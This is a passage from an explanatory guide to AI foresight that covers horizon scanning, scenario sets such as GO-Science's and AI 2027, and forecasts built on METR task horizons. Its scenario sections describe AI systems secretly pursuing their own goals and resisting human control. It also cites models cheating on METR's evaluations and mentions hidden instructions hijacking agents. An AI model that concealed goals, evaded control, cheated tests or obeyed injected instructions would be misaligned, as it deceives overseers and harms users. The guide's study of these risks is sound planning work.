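The alert also did not measure harm. Among posts about therapy but not companionship, 20% included a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Someone watching in 2024 would have learned that more people were discussing this use, but not whether it was hurting them.

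Finding that out is difficult too. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), a study of 185 reports of harm, raters judging whether each report described delusions had an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Users also can't report what they don't notice. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which covers 18 months of Reddit posts, points out that an AI agent's confident tone can hide a privacy or security failure from the user.

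The amount of discussion about a use can understate or overstate how common it is. Posts about programming fell from 5.0% to 1.6% of the forum, perhaps because using ChatGPT for code had become too ordinary to mention, or because programmers had moved to other forums. Emotional uses made up only 1.9% of messages in OpenAI's count, yet they featured in at least 30.5% of the complaints that Dai and colleagues examined from the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.

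### How many signals come to nothing

Besides therapy, at least a dozen topics outside the emotional group rose clearly over the three years, including slow responses, lost conversations and privacy concerns. By the fitted trends, posts about therapy increased about fivefold and posts about hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) increased eightfold. Some of these topics matter a great deal, but others were passing annoyances. An alert on gratitude towards ChatGPT would have come at about the same time as the one on therapy, and Dai and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought the gratitude alert important.

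They don't count how many alerts a full system would have sent about topics that turned out not to matter. The 1-in-10 limit only covers alerts about topics that hadn't really grown, and a topic can grow a lot and still be irrelevant to safety.

A filter can sound fairly accurate and still pass mostly useless signals. Suppose a scanning team collects 200 signals in a year and 10 of them matter. Its filter keeps 80% of those 10 and wrongly keeps 15% of the other 190, so 8 useful signals and about 28 useless ones pass. Only 22% of the signals that pass matter, and the team has lost 2 important ones.

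Catching all 10 would barely improve the mix, since about 28 useless signals would still come through. Rejecting more of the irrelevant ones helps much more. If the filter wrongly kept only 5% of them, about 18 signals would remain, 8 of which would matter. The shop could also apply the original filter twice, which would leave about 11 signals, 6 of them useful, but would lose 4 of the 10 that matter. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that errors in the two rounds are independent. The same people are likely to misjudge the same signals again, so it makes sense for others to do the second round, as when the Cambridge organisers assigned issues to non-experts.

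How strictly the shop should filter signals depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If someone can check a signal in an hour, 28 false alarms take less than a week of work, and missing the first cheap voice cloner could do far more harm than losing that time. The shop should therefore filter loosely at first and become strict only when a signal would lead to an expensive change.

### Language models as scanners

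Language models greatly reduce the work of loose filtering. They can read thousands of pages in many languages, merge reports of the same event and suggest which assumption each event threatens. Miles and colleagues see possible uses for AI at every stage of a scan, though few in setting its goals, which depend on what an organisation values.

In 2024, Miles and colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot about different types of weak signal for disease outbreaks, and then about signals that a disease would spread beyond the first outbreak. The two answers were practically identical. Today's models are far more capable, but a scanner should still check whether a new question has produced new information. Miles and colleagues also warn of invented facts, so every signal on the short list needs a source that a person has opened.

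It is harder to notice what a model misses than what it invents. A model can easily find a subject that fills the news, but a new fraud technique may exist only in a private chat group or a bank's unpublished records. A model may also put something new into a familiar category. If the shop's scanner files every voice-cloning story under "celebrity deepfakes", nobody will connect those stories with requirement A. A scanner that reads the open web can also come across hidden instructions, the attack that requirement B covers, so it should have no access to the refund system.

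The shop can estimate how much its scanner misses by mixing in old signals now known to be important and counting how many the scanner keeps. This test can overstate how well a language model scans, because the model may have learned during training which signals turned out to matter. Signals that appeared after the model's training data ends are a fairer test, but the shop may have to wait a year or more to learn which of them mattered.

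## Building a set of scenarios

A scan lists developments one at a time, but their effect on a safety requirement often depends on which of them arrive together. For example, a detector for synthetic speech would stop helping the invented shop once customers' AI assistants start to phone. Planners use scenarios to examine such combinations. Even a short list of uncertainties allows far more combinations than anyone can write up, so building a set mostly means deciding which ones to leave out.

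### Two uncertainties in a grid

The simplest method crosses two critical uncertainties, each with two outcomes, to give four scenarios. For the shop, these could be the quality of detectors and the number of customers who use AI assistants. Voice clones are already cheap, so the price of a convincing fake is no longer very uncertain and would be a weaker choice.

| | Few customers use AI assistants | Many customers use AI assistants |
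|---|---|---|
| Detectors keep up with new fakes | The shop can block cloned voices | The shop blocks thieves, but also honest customers' assistants |
| Detectors fall behind | Thieves with cloned voices get through | The shop can't tell a thief's clone from a customer's assistant, and claims pile up |

A team can draw this grid in an afternoon and remember all four scenarios without notes, but it leaves out anything that isn't on its axes. Hidden instructions, the subject of requirement B, don't appear in any of the four, so a team that planned only with this grid could easily forget them.

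The two factors also have to vary independently. Suppose the shop had crossed how capable AI becomes with how widely people use it. People tend to use better systems more, so the writers would struggle to write a convincing scenario in which capable AI is little used or weak AI is widely used. That would leave them with only two scenarios, one in which AI is capable and widely used and one in which it is neither.

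### Combining many factors

Morphological analysis can handle more than two factors. Planners list several outcomes for each factor, form every possible combination and delete the ones that contain a contradiction. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used a version of this method in 2023 to prepare for the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

For GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the team consulted more than 70 experts and grouped an initial 27 uncertainties into five: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. It gave each of the five two extreme outcomes, which it called an "unrealistically binary simplification", producing 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team then tested every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Experts voted on these to find a varied and interesting set, and five became the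 final scenarios. Because the vote favoured variety, these five are not necessarily the most likely futures.

Planners check pairs of outcomes because a single contradiction can rule out many combinations. If mass job losses can't happen while hardly anyone uses AI, planners can discard every combination that contains both. With five factors and two outcomes per factor, this doesn't reduce the number of checks. There are 10 pairs of factors, each with 4 possible pairs of outcomes, so planners make 40 checks when there are only 32 full combinations.

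The method is much more useful with finer scales. The revised British set, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), scores six factors from 1 to 5, which allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The six factors form 15 pairs, each with 5 × 5 = 25 possible pairs of scores, so there are 15 × 25 = 375 pairs of scores to check. Each pair of scores that fails rules out 5⁴ = 625 combinations. If 100 of the 375 failed at random, about 130 combinations would be left.

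Some contradictions involve three factors, so checking only pairs will miss them. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, combined nine yes-or-no factors into 512 combinations and checked triplets as well as pairs. One factor was whether a single developer is at least a year ahead of all the others. Another was whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The Centre decided that both could be true only if countries had also signed a binding agreement on AI safety, presumably because the leader could then be an international consortium. This rule depends on an unstated assumption that the leader isn't Chinese, since a Chinese developer with a year's lead would meet both conditions without any agreement.

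Judgements like this one strongly influence the scenarios, but readers of the finished versions rarely see them. The Centre for Future Generations also ruled out an escalating arms race between the US and China unless AI can at least triple the speed of AI research, arguing that AI would otherwise be unlikely to become a high enough priority for national security. Yet one of GO-Science's 2026 scenarios comes close to the combination it ruled out, with slow AI progress, conflict in East Asia and a world largely split into American and Chinese spheres of influence.

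Teams also delete combinations that they consider possible. The Centre for Future Generations left out the combination in which powerful open-weight models exist but are not misused on a large scale, because it wanted a manageable number of scenarios and thought that misuse mattered more for policy. That choice makes sense for an official preparing for misuse, but one deciding whether to ban open-weight models would also need the case in which the models do little harm. Anyone who reuses another team's scenarios should therefore ask which combinations were deleted and why.

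The choice of factors matters just as much. The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible. It dropped those that act mainly through other factors, such as a global recession, which would slow AI by making it harder to fund. It also dropped job losses, because they depend largely on how well AI can work on its own. In 2026, GO-Science instead made job losses a separate factor.

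### The British revision of June 2026

In 2023, GO-Science treated job losses as part of how widely people use AI. It separated the two after comments from reviewers, because a technology can be in use everywhere and still replace few workers. The 2023 scenario about mass job losses scored only 3 out of 5 for use. The revision raised this to 5, since so many firms would have to adopt AI before it could displace that many people. The 2023 team couldn't have caught the mismatch by checking pairs of factors, because job losses and use belonged to the same factor.

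GO-Science also moved limits on computing power and data from access to capability, which they affect more directly. It rewrote all the evidence, because AI had become much more capable since 2023, investment had grown and China had become the leader in open-weight models. The new scenarios have these scores:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
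| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A higher score means more of the factor, so a 5 is good news for security and bad news for job losses. The scale covers only what GO-Science considers plausible by 2030. Even a 1 for capability means AI that is substantially better than in 2026. (In its comparison with the old set, GO-Science gives Slow Burn a 2 for access instead of a 3.)

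Slow Burn replaced a scenario called "AI Disappoints". GO-Science now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint outright, because companies would keep finding new uses for existing systems even if progress slowed. Open Frontier, in which open-weight models nearly catch up with the best closed ones, replaced "AI Wild West". Its capability score was lowered from 3 to 1 so that it would represent a slowdown.

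Transformation Economy updates the job-loss scenario. Take-Off merges two overlapping old scenarios about advanced AI. In it, the leading system has secretly acquired the goal of resisting human control, and its operators dismiss the warnings because they are in an arms race.

The revision added a largely favourable scenario, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The 2023 team had left out any such scenario because most of the experts it spoke to thought that a good outcome would require government action. In Augmented Growth, AI improves quickly, but people stay involved in most tasks, the economy booms and overall unemployment remains stable.

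### Scenarios ordered by speed

Another way to build a set of scenarios is to vary one factor, the speed of AI progress, and describe what AI could do at each speed. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD and published in February 2026, describes four such classes of scenario, using evidence up to October 2025. The task lengths below are how long a human expert would need for software tasks that AI completes more than half the time.

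| Class | AI in 2030 | Length of software tasks | Past parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much as in 2025, and still in need of detailed prompts and checking | 4 hours | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant for clearly defined tasks | 2 days | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Able to do many professional tasks on a computer with only general direction | 24 days | The power of computer chips, which doubled about every two years for five decades |
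| Progress accelerates | As good as people or better at most or all mental tasks | More than a month | The cost of DNA sequencing, which fell faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

Hobbs and colleagues calculated these lengths from tests in which the length of software tasks AI could finish had doubled every seven months. For "progress stalls", they assumed one more doubling. For "progress continues", they kept the same pace, and for "progress slows", they made each doubling take 30% longer than the one before.

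If each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, the length grows far less over five years. At a steady 7 months per doubling, it doubles between eight and nine times and grows about 380-fold. If the first doubling takes 7 months, the second 9.1 and the third 11.8, the fifth isn't complete until month 63, so the length grows less than 32-fold.

Ordering scenarios by speed makes it easy to consider how much AI progress a requirement can withstand. Hobbs and colleagues also give arguments for and against each class of scenario, so readers can judge them separately. One argument for a stall is that training models to reason may not help much outside mathematics and coding. One argument against a stall is that developers keep finding more efficient methods. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

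The four classes describe little about who can use the best systems or what criminals do with them, and two worlds with equally capable AI can differ greatly in both. They are also based on the assumption that different abilities will keep improving at roughly their present relative rates. Hobbs and colleagues added two variants to each class to loosen that assumption. In "Socially-Limited AI", for example, systems become better at text but still perform poorly in live social situations. Such a system could write hundreds of convincing refund claims for a thief but still be detected in a phone call.

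"Progress stalls", the OECD's lowest class of scenario, needed updating almost immediately. In it, the best models can complete 4-hour software tasks around half the time in 2030. GO-Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, showing that the best models could already complete tasks of about 12 hours at that rate by February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. Two years earlier the figure had been about 4 minutes.

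AI progress in software can therefore no longer plateau at roughly the 2025 level, though it could still stall at a higher one. Hobbs and colleagues mention that progress could stay rapid until 2027 and then stop. A planner should keep the plateau scenarios but raise the capability level at which they start. METR's tasks have clear right answers, so they are weaker evidence about messier work, where AI may have improved less.

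### One detailed, dated story

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, instead tells a single story, at times month by month. In it, an invented American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. Early in 2027 China steals one of OpenBrain's models, and soon afterwards the company has an AI that writes software better than the best human programmers. By the autumn a newer model, Agent-4, is secretly pursuing goals of its own, and someone leaks a memo about it to the press.

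The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing against China, and AI wipes out nearly all of humanity in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and replaces Agent-4 with systems that people can understand and control, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

Writing a scenario as a story with dates means deciding who does what next and how long it takes. If security fails, the writers must say who stole what and why nobody stopped them. This often exposes gaps that a table of scores would hide. It also produces numbers that others can use. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's computing power grows 3.4-fold a year, and the Centre for Future Generations used the story's estimates of the largest feasible training runs as an upper limit for most of its own scenarios.

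Even if *AI 2027* had only ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all ten would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Its writers have since revised their dates, but the sequence of events could still be right even if the dates are wrong. More seriously, a reader of one vivid story may stop thinking about other scenarios.

The Centre for Future Generations tried to get the detail without relying on one story. It sorted the combinations that survived its checks into about ten groups and drafted a year-by-year story for each main narrative. Twenty experts from outside industry then commented. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, presented the result as five scenarios with alternative endings:

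- **The Plateau:** developers run short of good training data and progress slows.
- **Big AI:** three American companies dominate the market, and governments struggle to control them.
- **Diplomacy:** a serious incident pushes governments to cooperate on safety.
- **Arms Race:** the US and China compete until open conflict breaks out, or settle into a long standoff.
- **Take-off:** AI speeds up its own development and quickly surpasses people.

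The endings are especially useful for planning. In The Plateau, a fictional company bets on a training run with five times as much computing power as any public model's. In one ending, the result is disappointing, AI shares crash and people have time to adjust to cheap and useful tools. In the other, the run succeeds, and an open-weight rival model appears four months later. By December 2027, outsiders have removed its safeguards, and criminals use it for automated hacking that overwhelms many smaller companies.

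Both endings share the same history until the middle of 2027, so a reader can see how much depends on one result. The second ending also puts roughly half a year of lead time between the breakthrough and the attacks, a figure planners can challenge if they think it is too long or too short.

Özcan and colleagues also place the five scenarios on a grid with two axes, the speed of progress and how concentrated development is. The grid helps readers compare the scenarios, which were developed with another method. Like other two-axis grids, it leaves out some important differences. Diplomacy and Arms Race, for example, differ largely in whether governments cooperate, which neither axis measures.

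### Number, horizon, probabilities and government action

Planners have to decide how many scenarios to write, whatever method they use. GO-Science has five, and Hobbs and colleagues have four with eight variants. The Centre for Future Generations limited itself to a maximum of ten to avoid overwhelming its readers. A small organisation that has to check every requirement in every scenario will probably manage three or four.

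A scenario's end date should depend on how long the organisation needs to change its plans. If the shop needs a year to replace its login system, a scenario set six months ahead leaves too little time to do so. A scenario set in 2040 doesn't help either, because the shop will have replaced the system by then anyway. The GO-Science scenarios stop at 2030, with only a few points about each one's path to 2040.

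A set of scenarios can become outdated quickly, even when its end date is near. The Centre for Future Generations spent eight months turning its first combinations into finished scenarios. During that time, the Chinese company DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models, and the Centre changed an ending of its Take-off scenario to include developers in more countries.

None of the three organisations gave its scenarios probabilities. GO-Science put likelihoods outside the scope of its work. The Centre for Future Generations considered them but left them out because it wanted readers to take each possibility seriously. Hobbs and colleagues thought the uncertainty was too great, but they asked nine experts what they expected. The answers matched "progress slows" and "progress continues", although all the experts thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Reporting these answers gives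 readers some idea of expert opinion without implying false precision.

Planners also have to decide whether governments act in the scenarios. GO-Science leaves out any intervention by the British government so that officials can test their own policies. This is sensible, since nobody can measure what a law would add to a scenario that already includes it. But the rule is hard to follow consistently. In Augmented Growth, safety depends partly on international standards agreed by the EU and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK, so the scenario contains at least one British policy.

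Özcan and colleagues let governments react in their scenarios. After the wave of hacking in The Plateau, for instance, the US, the EU and China ban the open publication of models trained above a certain scale. This makes the story more believable and shows officials what pressure they might face, but they can't use a story that ends with a ban to test whether the ban would be worthwhile. The shop could combine the two approaches by leaving out its own decisions and including those of banks, phone companies and regulators.

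### Common faults and how to spot them

Readers given slow, medium and fast scenarios tend to treat the medium one as the forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the average expert expected about half the panel to choose "moderate". An early sign of this is that people start calling one scenario the "base case". An even number of scenarios helps a little, but readers can still settle on the two in the middle.

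The problem is worse when the middle scenario is also the pleasant one. In GO-Science's set, Augmented Growth has a middle score for capability and the highest scores for security and cooperation. A department that expects AI progress to continue at its present pace could choose this scenario for its capability score and end up assuming that safety will improve too. Transformation Economy has the same capability score but much less cooperation and far more job losses, so officials should use the two together.

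If two factors rise and fall together across all the scenarios, the set can't show what happens when one is high and the other is low. The easiest way to find this fault is to check the table of scores for combinations that no scenario has. In GO-Science's table, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. GO-Science acknowledges that it generally assumed better AI would lead to more use, and that legal or cultural barriers could prevent this.

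Those three scenarios also have access scores of 3 or less, so the set contains no future in which AI advances quickly and open-weight models match the best closed ones. The shop should worry about that future because thieves could use the best tools for free while shops and banks were still deciding whether to buy a defence.

Planners should delete only contradictory combinations and keep those that are merely unusual. For example, AI could not cause mass job losses if almost no one used it. Very capable AI that businesses are slow to adopt is quite possible, however, and a requirement might fail in that scenario in a way that more typical scenarios would not reveal.

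Scenarios can also reduce safety to a single scale from bad to good. GO-Science's security score combines whether AI does what its operators intend, whether people can control it, whether they can understand its reasoning and how much criminals exploit it. Slow Burn and Transformation Economy both score 4, but criminals can still hijack AI agents in Slow Burn, whereas in Transformation Economy agents have become harder to hijack and other serious misuse continues. Requirement B, which limits the success of hidden instructions, would therefore be at much greater risk in Slow Burn.

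Take-Off has the same fault at the low end of the scale. It scores 1 because the leading system conceals its goals, even though the leading systems also resist users' attempts to trick them into ignoring their safeguards. A stranger case in the old set was a scenario about an AI system so general that it might be impossible to evaluate fully, which scored 4 out of 5 for safety until the revision lowered it to 1.

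If two scenarios have the same safety score but call for different safeguards, the planner should split safety into separate factors. The Centre for Future Generations used separate factors from the start, one for guardrails against misuse and another for whether AI shares its developer's goals.

The shop can avoid all three faults with a small set of its own. It adds hidden instructions to the two factors in its grid, which makes eight combinations, none of them contradictory. It then picks four for 2029:

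| Scenario | Detectors of fake voices | Customers' AI assistants | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect fakes | Fall behind | Few | Familiar kinds |
| Long queue | Keep up | Many | Familiar kinds |
| New tricks | Keep up | Few | New kinds |
| All at once | Fall behind | Many | New kinds |

Each problem appears once alone and once with the others. For any two factors, every pair of outcomes appears exactly once, so the shop covers all the pairs with half as many scenarios as there are possible combinations. The set has no moderate scenario that the shop could comfortably settle on, and the threats to each requirement have separate columns. It leaves out the scenario in which nothing goes wrong, but the shop could add that one to find out which new safeguards would waste money in that case.

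## Putting dates and probabilities on the uncertain parts

The shop's four scenarios are all set in 2029, so they don't show which problem will arrive first or how long the shop has to prepare for it. A whole scenario is too detailed to forecast usefully, but people can estimate the probability that a specific event in it will happen by a given date.

### Four ways to make a forecast

Trend extrapolation extends a measured trend into the future to put dates on a scenario. The shop could record how often newly published attacks get past its agent and project that rate over the next year. This only works if whatever drove the trend continues.

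Expert surveys help when there is no trend to extend, such as when a shop wants to predict how many customers will let an AI assistant phone it. The spread of the answers can be more useful than the median. If half the experts expect almost no such calls and the other half expect thousands, the shop has found a critical uncertainty and should write scenarios for both outcomes.

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions and the organisers score them once the facts are known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Online platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold collect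 forecasts year-round. According to RAND's 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, these forecasts react to news faster than annual surveys. Where people bet real money, though, few want to tie it up for decades, so one wealthy participant can easily shift the odds on a distant question.

A conditional forecast answers a question of the form "if X, how likely is Y?" The shop might ask how likely thieves are to steal a large sum with cloned voices within a year if detectors of fake voices fall behind. It can ask this twice, first assuming that it keeps the voice check and then assuming that it switches to login codes. The difference between the two probabilities is an estimate of how much the switch would help. RAND's review recommends such questions because knowing only that an event has a 20% chance doesn't help an official much in deciding whether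 a policy would change that chance.

Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as claims about cause. Suppose the shop asks how much voice fraud there will be if most banks drop their voice checks. Forecasters might give a high number, because banks would probably drop the checks only after large thefts. A planner could wrongly conclude that dropping the checks would cause the fraud, when the forecasters meant that fraud would lead banks to drop the checks.

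### Extrapolating METR's task lengths

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks one of the most widely cited trends in AI, the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. It measures task difficulty rather than the time an agent spends working, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

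A forecaster extrapolates from a starting point, a target and a doubling time. The number of doublings is log₂(target ÷ start). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. A work month is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times as long, so the horizon has to double 3.8 times. If each doubling takes seven months, close to the average since 2019, AI reaches month-long tasks in spring 2028. If each takes four months, it gets there in May 2027.

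METR published updated measurements in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to the main figures, which Faisal relays from The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, a work month is 2.1 doublings away.

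| Starting point | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours in February 2026 | Spring 2028 | May 2027 | March 2027 |
| 40 hours in November 2026 | Early 2028 | July 2027 | July 2027 |

With the new starting point, the slow date is earlier and the fast dates are later. Growth from 12 to 40 hours in nine months is one doubling every 5.2 months, which is between the two rates in the original calculation. GPT-6 Astra came out before METR's report, so a stricter calculation would start sooner, and all the dates in the second row would be slightly earlier.

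The starting point is at least as uncertain as the pace. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which collects METR's results, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. At four months per doubling, models would reach month-long tasks in October 2027 if we start from the lower end, or in August 2026, which has already passed, if we start from the upper end.

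### What the task lengths leave out

The interval is so wide because METR had few long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the set it used until the November update take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. When METR (2026) enlarged that set in January, only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. The November update adds much longer tasks, but their human times are also estimates.

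The pace of the trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual differences between people, could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size equals 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the latest pace and eight at the old one.

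Measurements are less reliable when models cheat. Metavert reports that METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the curves for 26 AI systems without this assumption. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models covered most of that easier range in 2024. Some of the faster growth since 2023 may therefore come from the scale, and a forecaster who extrapolates that growth could predict later steps too early.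 Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no existing scale of AI ability has equal steps, so nobody can establish that AI is "improving exponentially". That is a good reason to avoid the phrase, but a planner can still use the trend to estimate when AI will complete tasks of a particular length.

The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 95% horizon would be about 5 minutes. METR doesn't publish horizons for very high success rates, because a few faulty test tasks could distort them. The trend helps thieves well before it helps the shop, because a thief who can try again all day may be satisfied with 50% success, while the shop can't rely on an AI that wrongly judges half of all refund claims.

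METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can check the answers. In its November update, METR also tested judgement by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI describes trying six models on the group's own work. None met the group's standard for employees, including the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

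*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap between AI's time horizons on METR's scale and in real work, using data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. It puts the best model's 80% horizon on METR's scale at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. This was 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon at Google (about 9 minutes).

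But Naam derived the 26.7 hours from an index of other benchmarks, and METR never measured them. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a measured 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in April, which on METR's trend would have reached only about seven hours by September. That would be about 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The gap is still huge, which is a strong reason not to read a one-month horizon as the ability to replace an employee for a month.

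Progress could also speed up if AI does more of the research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

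An AI agent with a one-month horizon could probably run a fraud against the shop for weeks, opening accounts, filing claims and changing tactics after each refusal. If frontier models reach that horizon in July 2027 and open-weight models follow 3 to 12 months later, thieves could first run such an agent on their own machines sometime between October 2027 and July 2028, well before the shop's scenarios for 2029. Fraud is messier than METR's tasks, so these dates may be too early. But every attempt has a clear result, since the shop either pays the refund or doesn't, and AI has improved fastest on tasks with clear results.

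### How accurate the forecasts have been

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks. The participants included experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier, mostly short-term questions. Some of the questions were about how well AI would do on standard tests by mid-2025. The institute later checked how much probability each group had given to what actually happened:

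| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by more on every question. The participants also overestimated progress in some climate technologies, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. One explanation is that superforecasters rely on how fast things usually change, which works well for elections but badly for a technology that is improving unusually fast.

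The institute's 2025 study of AI and biological risk is more worrying for anyone who sets safety requirements. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do that before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, already matched such a team when the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test.

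A government that had scheduled new safeguards for 2030 on this advice would have been about five years late. The study was still useful, because the experts had also estimated what the safeguards would achieve. The median expert thought the risk would fall back to 0.4% if AI developers protected their models against misuse and companies that make DNA to order had to screen their orders and customers. A government could act on that forecast as soon as it learned that the date was wrong.

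The risk estimates are almost impossible to check. Even if the true risk is 1.5% a year, there is an 86% chance that ten years will pass without such an epidemic. At 0.3% a year the chance is 97%, so ten years without one would barely help anyone decide which estimate was better.

The institute's current expert panel disagrees widely about what AI will do in mathematics. On the question about a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a probability of at least 81% and another quarter gave no more than 30%, according to RAND's review. If the answer turns out to be yes, a forecast of 81% gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 30% gets 0.49. If it turns out to be no, they get 0.66 and 0.09. Either way, one of the two does worse than a forecast of 50%, which always gets 0.25.

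Even forecasters who study these trends closely have been too cautious. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI developers would have computing power comparable to the human brain's, and put the median date for human-level AI at around 2050. RAND's review cites newer analyses of the same kind that put it at around 2030. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast from that January that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months that seemed much too low. It looks better now, because Cotra had given a 20% chance of a horizon above about 40 hours, and METR's November figure was about 40 hours, although on a new set of tasks. Forecasts whose results land near the edge of the range have failed only if the results always land near the same edge.

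Some people instead expected faster progress than occurred. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August 2025. The best model's horizon was then 2 hours and 17 minutes, and no model passed 8 hours until about six months later.

*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress in its first year than actually occurred. Commenters in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that it had AI scoring 85% on a coding test by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. One commenter interpreted the scenario's fastest curve as predicting an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of the year. The highest METR measured for a model released in 2025 was 66 minutes. When the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions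 for 2025, it found that measured progress had been roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, a rate at which one year of the scenario would take about 18 months.

People disagree about whether the timeline in *AI 2027* is still too fast. In November 2026, Mowshowitz judged that AI was speeding up research several months earlier than in the story. That same month, Naam argued that the real tasks AI could complete were less than a hundredth as long as the story had claimed. They could both be right, because Mowshowitz was judging the pace of AI research and Naam the work a model can finish unaided. A company can speed up research considerably by giving AI thousands of short tasks, even if it can't finish long ones unaided.

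Most of these errors were underestimates of the speed of AI progress, but that doesn't justify making every date earlier. The clearest underestimates involve tests with right answers, which are also the tests developers try hardest to beat. The shop should take early dates seriously for a measurable ability, such as cloning a voice from five seconds of speech. How soon thieves will use that ability and how much they will steal with it depend on much more than the technology.

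### Weaknesses that more forecasts won't fix

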